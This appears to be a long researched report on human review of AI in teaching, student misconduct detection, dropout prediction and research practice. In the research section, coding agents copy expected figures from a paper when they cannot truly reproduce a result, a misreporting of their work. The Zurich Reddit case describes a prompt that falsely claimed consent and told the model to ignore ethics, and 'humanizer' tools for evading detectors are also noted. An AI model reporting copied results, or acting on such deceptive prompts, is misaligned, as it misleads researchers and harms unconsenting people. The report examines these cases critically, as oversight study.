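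Some tutors enjoyed learning from how the assistant answered questions, as did three of the five tutors interviewed in the UK trial. This makes the work more rewarding, but Faas and colleagues warn that tutors who learn how to explain statistics from the assistant may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

Several tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so one comment could cover them all. One of the American teachers wanted the system to flag conversations that needed attention, "instead of having to check each individual one". Another expected some parents to object to teachers watching what their children typed. At Saarland, students could opt out of having their conversations reviewed, which protects their privacy but means tutors may never see some of the assistant's mistakes.

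A study of eight tutors on one course can identify problems but cannot show how common they are. The group was too small for statistical tests, and the study had no comparison group. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, at a busy time in their own semester, and they received all six changes at once. The questionnaires also did not always match the discussions. Tutors praised the sense of community they got from peer sharing, yet all but one rated the work as no more relational than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact with peers may have made the tutors more aware of how little they had.

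For a course leader, the most important limitation is that the researchers studied the tutors' experience and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found. The study therefore cannot confirm that tutors review better when they enjoy it more, although they may well do so.

### Whether teacher involvement improves learning

This effort would be easier to justify if students learned more when teachers were involved. Several recent trials seem relevant, but their results conflict.

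*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports one of the most encouraging trials, which ran for eight weeks in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. In half the classes, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with questions instead of answers, in about half their lessons. The teacher set the objectives, wrote opening prompts, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. These classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

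Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, credits "a partnership between AI and educators" for the result. That may be right, but the other classes kept their usual lessons, without Gemini or the new lesson format. Some of the gain could therefore have come from working in pairs and discussing the answers, which a teacher can organise without AI.

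Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some year groups used the practice platform Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. A teacher or specialist led each small group, but students made little use of the AI. Achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much as one would expect from Khan Academy without the AI. The estimate for students who took part actively for a full year is 0.14. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises this higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

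Even when students made mistakes, the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of exercise sessions. According to Chalkbeat, the researchers suggested that "human attention is the key ingredient" in personalised learning. Their trial could not test this, because the comparison groups had teachers too. The trial's plan, registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI-Powered Tutoring*, also included compulsory teacher training and weekly progress meetings, so the students who got the software may have had better-supported teachers. Oreopoulos and Low themselves describe an experiment in which human tutors persuaded pupils to use reading software more, but achievement did not improve.

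The gains were larger in the trial by Li and colleagues, which covered 7,200 students at 19 universities. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students.

Li and colleagues think their tools worked because the instructors knew their students and subjects. This would be a strong argument for involving teachers before the AI is used, but the trial did not test it directly, because every class in the AI group used tools designed by its own instructor. Li and colleagues contrast their result with the harm found in other major studies, where researchers imposed a uniform design. But those studies differed in other ways too. For example, one took place in high schools.

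Students can also learn more with AI when no teacher is involved. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, with no AI allowed on either test. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. One short session is very different from a term of lessons, but the result suggests that teachers may not account for all the gains in teacher-led trials.

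Teachers' use of AI can also harm students. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers in a Turkish school chain. Most of them used it to create lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. The trial lasted ten weeks and included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to Jill Barshay's Hechinger Report column *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, republished by FutureEd. Students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Their average achievement did not change, but students of lower-performing teachers did worse.

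These teachers were in the loop, since they could have edited any of the material before students saw it. Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may have treated the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones used it unchanged. If he is right, the teachers who most needed to check the AI's work were the least likely to do so. But his explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the material. Teachers in the comparison group were also free to use other AI tools.

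To isolate the effect of oversight, a trial has to give every group the same AI and vary only what the overseer does. None of these trials did that. The mathematics experiment described earlier, from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), comes closer for oversight decisions made before students use the AI. It compared ordinary access to GPT-4 with a version that had safeguards, including hints designed by teachers. The success of the safeguards is fairly good evidence that configuration matters, but this tutor was carefully built, and a teacher with an hour at a workshop might not do as well.

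A field experiment in India comes closer to isolating the effect of adult support during use. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested whether stronger support for using Khan Academy improved learning in 83 government boarding schools that all had access to it, and found large gains. But helping pupils use practice software is a different job from checking an AI's answers.

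No comparable trial has tested whether approving messages or reviewing conversations helps students learn. Eedi could run one fairly easily by adding a group in which LearnLM's messages go straight to students and tutors read them soon afterwards. If those students did as well as the ones whose tutors approved every message, tutors could spend more time on students who were stuck.

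## Reviewing AI alerts about individual students

An AI alert points to a possible problem with a student, and a person has to decide whether the problem is real. Schools and universities use such alerts for suspected AI-written work, suspicious behaviour in monitored exams, and predicted failure or dropout. In each case, the system measures something other than what the institution wants to know.

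| Alert | What the system observes | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written work | Patterns in the wording of the finished text | How the student produced the text, and what help the rules allowed |
| Exam behaviour | Video, sound, keystrokes or mouse movements | Why the student looked away or stopped typing |
| Failure or dropout | Clicks, grades, attendance, sometimes home background | What is happening in the student's life, and whether help would work |

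### How many flagged students are innocent

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and 100 of them break the rules on AI. A detector catches 90 of those students (90%) and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900 (2%). So 18 of the 108 flagged students, or one in six, are innocent.

If only 20 students break the rules, the same detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980. More than half of the 38 flagged students are now innocent, although the detector is exactly as accurate as before. In general,

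share innocent = (1 − r) × f / [(1 − r) × f + r × d]

where r is the share of students who break the rules, f is the share of innocent essays the detector flags, and d is the share of rule-breaking essays it detects. If 560 of the 1,000 students break the rules, fewer than 2% of those flagged are innocent.

The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who honestly writes 30 essays has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of at least one, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer students would then get false flags, but those who did could look like repeat offenders.

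A detector's score does not give the probability that a particular student cheated. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. The score also does not reflect how common cheating is in that class.

### Current error rates

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial AI-text detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published writers and predated ChatGPT. Three leading models of the time wrote the AI passages, either from a short, plain prompt or in imitation of one of the writers.

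| Detector | Human writing wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI missed | Imitative AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

Even with no errors in 495 human-written passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or somewhat higher because each writer supplied five passages. At 0.6%, in the class where 20 students break the rules, about 6 of the 24 flagged students would be innocent.

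Evidence from university applicants is also fairly reassuring. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran AI detectors on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The study counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI written" verdicts, and looser settings produced many more errors. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

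Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants got more false flags than other applicants. In 2023, by contrast, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Some products may still have this problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic texts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. The editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

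Even a detector that rarely flags untouched human writing can flag a student who writes her own essay and asks an AI to polish it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on when the original had appeared. Such a flag correctly identifies AI wording, but the student may not have committed misconduct if the rules allow that kind of help. Some universities would not allow the help tested here, because the prompt asked for more than corrected grammar.

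Karr and colleagues also ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The detectors then flagged at most about 4% of them. A student who openly uses AI for polishing may therefore be more likely to face an accusation than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

Commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The underlying study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), found that open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text, so it is risky for a lecturer to check an essay with the first free tool they find.

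### Why a reviewer needs other evidence

Suppose a reviewer receives only the names and scores of the 108 flagged students. If she upholds every case, she punishes all 18 innocent students. If she dismisses half at random, she clears, on average, 9 innocent students and 45 who broke the rules, and one in six of the rest are still innocent. She could dismiss the cases with the lowest scores, but raising the detector's threshold would have the same effect. Her review adds no evidence, but her signature may make the accusation look better supported than it is.

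Reading an essay for signs of AI gives a reviewer limited help. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the one GPTZero had flagged as more AI-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. A reader who relies on style also uses much the same evidence as the detector, so her agreement does not independently confirm its result.

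More accurate software may make the reviewer's job harder. Some exam systems use face matching to check identity. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that stricter face-matching settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a much smaller share of those that remained. Something similar could happen with essays if the human-written ones that a good detector still flags are the ones most like AI writing.

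Drafts are more useful because they show how the student worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of innocent students can produce convincing drafts, and so can 10% of those who broke the rules. If the reviewer dismisses every case with convincing drafts, the innocent share falls from 17% of the original 108 students to 6% of those who remain. In the class with only 20 rule-breakers, it falls from 52% to 27%. Some of the remaining students are still innocent, so failing to produce drafts should not be enough to convict a student.

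### A procedure for reviewing a misconduct alert

Most of the steps below follow the advice on AI misconduct in the *Casework Note* from the OIA, the body that handles student complaints in England and Wales. The rule about closing cases in step 1 and the separate appeal in step 6 go further than the note.

1. **Look for evidence independent of the alert.** This could be a reference that does not exist, a document's version history, or a sharp difference from the student's earlier work. If there is none after a reasonable search, close the case.
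2. **Tell the student in writing** which rule she may have broken and why the university thinks so. Send her all the evidence, including the detector's report, in time for her to prepare.
3. **Hear her account.** Ask how she did the work and invite her to supply notes and drafts. An oral examination can test whether she understands the essay, but the examiner should allow for the time since she wrote it.
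4. **Let the reviewer dismiss the case.** The university has to prove misconduct, and the student does not have to disprove it. The reviewer should consider whether a disability or a second language could explain the style.
5. **Record the reasons** for the finding and the penalty, including why the student's evidence did not persuade the reviewer.
6. **Send any appeal to somebody else**, who had no part in the original decision.

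A university can have most of this in its rules without following it. The University of Melbourne requires evidence beyond Turnitin's AI report before staff allege misconduct, but students and tutors told Farrago, the student magazine, that staff often treat the flag as evidence.

### Where review failed and where it worked

In January 2026, a New York trial court annulled Adelphi University's finding against a first-year student with autism. According to the ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), Turnitin had scored his essay as 100% AI-generated. He denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The professor later told him by email that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default and suggested he contest the finding.

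Several people took part in this review, but it failed at almost every step. Adelphi did not consider the student's evidence or let him bring an adviser, and the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The court ordered the university to clear his record but did not decide who wrote the essay. The other detectors' results were no better as proof than Turnitin's, but the university was wrong to ignore them without giving a reason.

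Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a similar problem on a much larger scale. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated", but says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It also says it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector, but the internal documents indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

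Some students were harmed even though their cases were later dismissed. One nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her, and her transcript said "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. Students also said they had to prove their innocence, and staff asked some for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. ACU turned the detector off in March 2025, initially as a pilot (ACU, 2025).

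One of the case summaries in *AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) describes a review that worked. A student admitted during an oral examination that AI had helped write a dissertation, which made the case easier than most. The panel still considered the student's notes, written response and in-person account, and checked that the university had explained its AI policy. The OIA upheld the process and the mark of zero.

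In another case, the OIA found that a panel had misrepresented an international student's oral examination. The university claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The panel had also not considered any drafts, although asking for them was part of the university's own procedures. The OIA could establish all this because somebody had kept a full transcript.

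A university needs to explain its decision even when the evidence against a student looks strong. In one case, a postgraduate's essay contained references that did not exist, a common error in AI writing, but the student supplied earlier drafts and the correct sources. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found these unconvincing, and the university agreed to reconsider.

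### Whether to keep detectors

Other universities have dropped detection too. The University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, and the University of Cape Town followed in October, according to Cape Argus (2025). The notice *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (University of Waterloo, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that detectors are unreliable. The best products have improved since then, so the results on polished and disguised text are now a stronger reason for caution than those studies.

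The best argument for keeping detectors is that people suspect students of using AI even without them. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI but did not use a detector. In 2025, 56% of its applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written. In the two previous years, each such essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, after allowing for the quality of the essays and hundreds of other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this. But if readers were marking applicants down because they suspected AI use, those applicants had no hearing or appeal, and a good detector would have been more accurate.

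Detectors can also help staff choose what to examine. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that ranks students in a programming course for human review. In spring 2026, the course produced 7,769 submissions containing 381,748 saved changes to code, far more than staff could read. The tool's designers accept that it will miss some cases, and argue that a missed case affects only the student's own learning. That seems to understate the harm, since undetected cheating can also disadvantage honest classmates who compete for the same places and jobs.

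*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends responsible use over outright bans, with rules agreed by the whole institution rather than improvised by each instructor. A sensible rule would be to open only as many cases as staff can investigate properly, starting with the strongest. If a university can't afford the investigations, it should turn the detector off and spend the money on assessments that are harder to fake, such as supervised writing or a short conversation about the essay.

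### Alerts from monitored exams

Exam software can record that a candidate looked down for ten seconds, but not whether she was reading notes or thinking. EU law will treat such monitoring as high-risk. Experience suggests that reviewers will find most alerts false or impossible to prove. The EFF, a digital-rights campaign group, describes a California bar exam in which the software company ExamSoft flagged more than 3,000 candidates, over a third of the total. Further review cleared 98% of them and implicated 47.

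ExamSoft had told the US Senate that human proctors reviewed its videos and that a second person checked any discrepancies. If that happened here, two rounds of human review still left the bar with thousands of cases that the evidence did not support, and only the bar's own review protected the candidates. A reviewer should watch the recording before and after the flagged moment, ask the candidate about it, and look for separate evidence, such as notes in the room or an answer copied from elsewhere.

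Suspicious marks raise a similar difficulty. In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University set a take-home midterm and, after unusually high marks, a supervised final. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses the marks of the 59 students who finished the course. Their average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between a student's two marks was only 0.06. If anxiety or a harder final explained the fall, the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, because stronger students would still have tended to do better on both.

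Widespread use of AI would explain this pattern, but so would a final that tested substantially different skills. The professor could not tell from the marks which students, if any, had cheated. He voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade, under a rule he had announced beforehand. This meant he did not have to prove that any individual had cheated, but students who had done the midterm honestly also lost their marks.

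### Testing a dropout prediction with the student

A dropout alert should lead to an offer of help, so a false alarm usually does less harm than a false accusation, and missing a student who needs help may be worse than raising a false alarm. Staff can therefore act on weaker evidence, provided they treat the prediction as a reason to talk to the student and not as a fact about her.

The evidence behind an alert is often weak. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) compared 14 models and found that early clicks and the number of active weeks predicted dropout better than students' backgrounds did. The leading early model correctly identified which of two students would leave sooner about 67% of the time. The study suggests that a predicted risk above 30% could be a meaningful threshold for action. Even if the predictions are accurate,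 about seven in ten students at that threshold would not drop out.

Other systems rely more on students' backgrounds. In an example based on fieldwork, *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes an adviser at a public college with a list of forty students to contact. The system flags a nineteen-year-old largely because of her postcode, her funding and the fact that her parents did not go to college. It leaves an international student off the list because international students completed their courses at high rates in the past. The adviser can correct the first error by talking to the student, but she cannot discover the second from her list, so the college also needs to let teachers refer students and students ask for help themselves.

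In the review that Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend, the counsellor talks with the student to check the prediction against her circumstances. The counsellor could start by asking how the course is going, so that the prediction doesn't shape the whole conversation, and then explain what prompted the alert. A student with few clicks may have downloaded all the readings in the first week and need no help, or she may be working night shifts and need a different timetable more than extra tutoring. The counsellor should be free to close the alert, and the student should be able to correct the data or ask another adviser to look at it. Lecturers who mark her work don't need to see the alert.

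Somebody must also record what help each student received. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a dropout warning system for its middle schools that used more than 40 pieces of information about each student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no specific guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. So when a student rated high-risk went on to graduate, the state could not reliably tell whether the prediction had been wrong or a teacher had helped.

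## Checking AI's part in a research paper, from first search to peer review

Researchers who use AI in their own work are usually the first to oversee it. Nobody else sees which papers a search tool left out or how an analysis script changed between drafts, and a reviewer reading the finished paper months later has little chance of finding out. So the checks, and the records that let others repeat them, have to start early in the project.

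The fullest list of duties is in the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third version, May 2026). Researchers remain responsible for everything they publish, including anything AI wrote or calculated, and should disclose any "substantial" use of it. Using AI to interpret data, review the literature or develop hypotheses can count as substantial, but basic editing does not. Research organisations should train staff to verify AI output and track how staff use AI. Where possible, they should run AI tools on systems they control, so that nobody has to paste unpublished data into a commercial chatbot. Funders should ask applicants to declare substantial use, and remain fully responsible for their own use of AI.

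The guidelines are not binding, although a university or funder can adopt them as its own rules. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) add in *Research with AI Agents* that only people who can check a result can take responsibility for it. In their view, someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an AI agent has done one correctly. Their condition is close to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

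### Ethics approval

In a 2025 case at the University of Zurich, an ethics committee reviewed the study in advance and researchers checked the AI's output, but neither step protected the people involved.

The study took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling anyone. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the argument could suit them. The researchers later informed the forum's moderators, who told its members in April 2025.

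The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was not harmful. They were in the loop by the causal test described earlier, but they checked only the text of each comment, and the main problem was the deception. A polite, well-argued comment from an invented rape survivor would pass their check and still deceive someone who had never agreed to take part.

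The ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

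The researchers argued that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be in realistic conditions, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using old posts from the forum, without experimenting on its members. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, the committee promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

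A model's built-in safeguards could not have replaced the committee, because a model has to rely on what the researcher tells it. The prompt for the model that profiled the forum's members falsely stated that they had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. A committee that asks to see the prompts can catch such a false claim. It should also ask what personal data will go into the model, since the European Commission advises against giving other people's data to external AI systems without their consent or another legal basis.

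The researcher should keep the approved plan, the exact prompts, the name and version of each model, and a dated note of every change. If a change affects what participants see or what information the AI gets about them, she should stop until the committee has considered it.

### Searching the literature

AI models used to invent many of the references they gave. Models that search the web do this less often. However, according to research that Lotz and Wenzel cite, roughly a quarter to a half of the citations from current models with web search point to a real, relevant source that does not support the claim.

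Checking that a reference exists takes much less time than checking that it supports the claim it is cited for. Suppose an AI tool gives a researcher 60 references. Confirming that they exist takes 3 hours, at 3 minutes each. Opening each paper and reading the relevant part to confirm that it supports the claim takes 15 hours, at 15 minutes each. If between a quarter and a half of the references exist but don't support the claims, the 3-hour check misses all 15 to 30 of them. The 15-hour check takes between 30 minutes and an hour for each one she finds.

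She could save time by reading only the references her argument depends on and confirming that the rest exist. If it depends on 20 of them, the reading takes 5 hours, and confirming the other 40 takes another 2. But at an error rate of a quarter, about 10 of those 40 would still not support what she cites them for. She would do better to leave out the ones she has no time to read.

She can also ask the tool to quote the passage that supports each claim and look for it in the paper. Lotz and Wenzel did this for their own article and still read every work they cited. They found occasional mistakes, including one-sided assessments and wrong author names. A genuine quotation can also mislead, for example if the next sentence in the paper qualifies it.

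None of these checks will find a relevant paper that the tool missed. The researcher can quickly test for gaps by seeing whether the search returns five or ten important papers she already knows. If it misses several, she needs to search in other ways too. She should record the tool, the date and the search terms, and note the supporting passage next to each important reference, so that a co-author can recheck a claim in a minute or two.

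Some authors evidently skip even the 3-hour check. The news site ChatAI reports that a study in *The Lancet* looked for fabricated references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The 2026 figure is still less than 0.4% of papers, but it excludes real references that don't support the claims they are cited for, which are probably much more common.

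Peer reviewers do not reliably catch invented references either. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported more than 100 of them in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had already accepted.

### Checking data and code

An AI-written analysis script that runs but gives a plausible wrong answer is more dangerous than one that crashes, because a crash at least tells the researcher that something is wrong. Suppose she has data on 1,000 pupils and asks AI to add information about their schools. If one school appears twice in the school file, its pupils will appear twice in the combined data, and every later calculation will count them twice. She could find the error in seconds by comparing the number of rows before and after, but she has to think of doing it.

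Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people find errors like this. At seven one-day events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours for three tasks:

- reproduce selected results by running the original code on the original data
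- look for coding errors
- propose and carry out two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up

Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. People in the AI-led teams could upload the paper, data and code, and run what ChatGPT wrote, but the organisers asked them not to read the files themselves.

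| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Major errors were those that could affect a paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. Teams with AI assistance found fewer than half as many of these as teams without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The groups did not differ clearly on anything else in the table. Members of the AI-assisted teams later said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but they did not reproduce results or find their first error measurably faster.

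The experiment does not show why the assisted teams missed more major errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much, or spent time on prompts that the others spent reading code. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people working without AI may have tried harder because they knew they were in a comparison. The gap may differ in size elsewhere, since the events used only 12 papers and the best results came from teams working without AI in Stata, a statistics program. Still, the result is a good reason for researchers to read through their code once on their own before asking AI to look for mistakes.

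The AI-led result is easier to explain. People who could not read the paper or the code had little chance of noticing when ChatGPT was wrong. They were also using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024. Agents have improved a lot since then.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. The table compares earlier results on similar work with the two agents' results on a stricter score, which counts a paper as correct only if the agent got every task from it right.

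| Year of model | System | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ChatGPT in AI-led teams | Selected results from 12 papers | 37% of teams |
| 2024 | Agent using GPT-4o | Hardest level of CORE-Bench | 19% |
| 2025 | Agent using Claude Opus 4.1 | Hardest level of CORE-Bench | 51.1% |
| 2026 | Codex | 54 social science papers | 35.8% of papers |
| 2026 | Claude Code | 54 social science papers | 78.0% of papers |

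CORE-Bench is an older set of reproduction tasks from computer science, social science and medicine. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but Claude Code ran without human help and fixed every missing package and broken file path it encountered, while Codex often failed on such problems. Newer models have since replaced both.

These agents would probably be far better than the AI-led teams at reproducing results, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether they would also find more major errors. Their tasks came only from code that had already given identical results three times, and the agents had to report those results, not judge whether the code was right. An agent can therefore get full marks by reporting the results of an analysis that counts some pupils twice.

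The same study shows how a researcher can spoil an agent's check by telling it what to expect. For ten of the tasks, the necessary data or code was missing, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the available data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. When they were wrong, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper.

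In a further test, the agents received the paper and an instruction to choose the analyses that best matched it. Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the errors to the instruction, but Claude Code had done slightly worse with the paper alone, so seeing the answers seems to have been enough to lead that agent astray. With only ten tasks, each run three times, the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, it takes little effort to keep the expected results out of the agent's folder and to ask it what the code produces instead of asking it to confirm a finding.

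Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers and had them write the analysis from scratch. They hid the results and the original code because agents in early trials had often copied the published results. The three agents that best matched the papers on whether an effect was positive or negative did so for about 85% to 91% of the coefficients.

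When the results differed, the cause was more often a gap in the paper's description than a mistake by the agent, although Kohler and colleagues relied on another AI model to trace the causes. A researcher could check her own paper the same way before submitting it. If an agent with her data and methods section gets a different answer, either the agent is wrong, her code has a bug, or her methods section omits a step that readers need. Brodeur and colleagues cite figures showing that reproducing a study by hand costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, so few authors would pay for it themselves.

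AI can also write tests for its own code, but Lotz and Wenzel warn that someone has to check whether those tests cover the right thing. The researcher should decide what counts as a correct result before seeing the output. In the example above, she could require exactly 1,000 rows after the files are combined.

The researcher's records should include the untouched raw data, the final script, the model's name and version, and the important prompts. The script should calculate every number in the paper from the data. Kohler and colleagues searched their agents' code for results that the agents had typed in instead of calculating, and a co-author can do the same.

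### Writing, authorship and disclosure

Even light editing by AI can change what a paper claims. If the researcher writes that a programme "may have helped some pupils" and the AI changes this to "helped pupils", the sentence is clearer but overstates the finding. The researcher should keep the earlier draft and compare it with the edited version sentence by sentence, especially in the abstract and conclusion.

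An AI system cannot be an author. The European Commission explains that authorship implies agency and responsibility, which only people have. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, takes the same position and asks authors to describe how they used AI.

A useful disclosure is specific enough for a reviewer to know what to check. "We used AI tools in preparing this manuscript" could mean anything from a spelling check to an invented analysis. Lotz and Wenzel give a better example in their own article. They used AI agents to search the literature, check supporting passages against the full texts, help with wording and criticise the argument, and they used an image model to make one figure. They state that they read every cited work and checked every statement themselves. For a data analysis, the European Commission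 suggests adding the tool's version and the date, and sharing prompts and outputs where relevant.

Authors who disclose their use of AI may be judged more harshly for it. The Commission cites research in which readers gave writing a lower score when they knew that AI had assisted with it. It asks research organisations and funders to make sure that nobody suffers for disclosing, but does not explain how. An editor could help by withholding the disclosure from reviewers until they have submitted their first assessment, though they would then have less guidance on what to check.

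Some organisers penalise undisclosed AI use instead. For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. It also said it would reject papers without review if they made extensive, undisclosed use of AI. This rule is hard to enforce fairly against well-edited text, for the same reasons that AI detectors are risky evidence against students. Invented references are much better evidence, because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

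### Submitting to arXiv

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before or instead of sending them to a journal. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is suitable, but do not review it in depth. AI has greatly increased the number of papers they have to read, and arXiv has responded with restrictions, which Gault (2026) describes. In late 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

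In May, it added a one-year ban that can apply to every listed author if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Economist Writing Every Day, an economics blog, gives invented references and leftover chatbot remarks as examples. This standard doesn't rely on a detector's score, but it will mostly catch careless authors. The shared penalty also gives every co-author a reason to read the whole paper. It seems fair to the person who wrote the text, but rather harsh on a statistician who contributed one table.

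Critics doubted that arXiv could apply the rule to so many papers, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026). In October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

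| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month under the cap | 42,152 |

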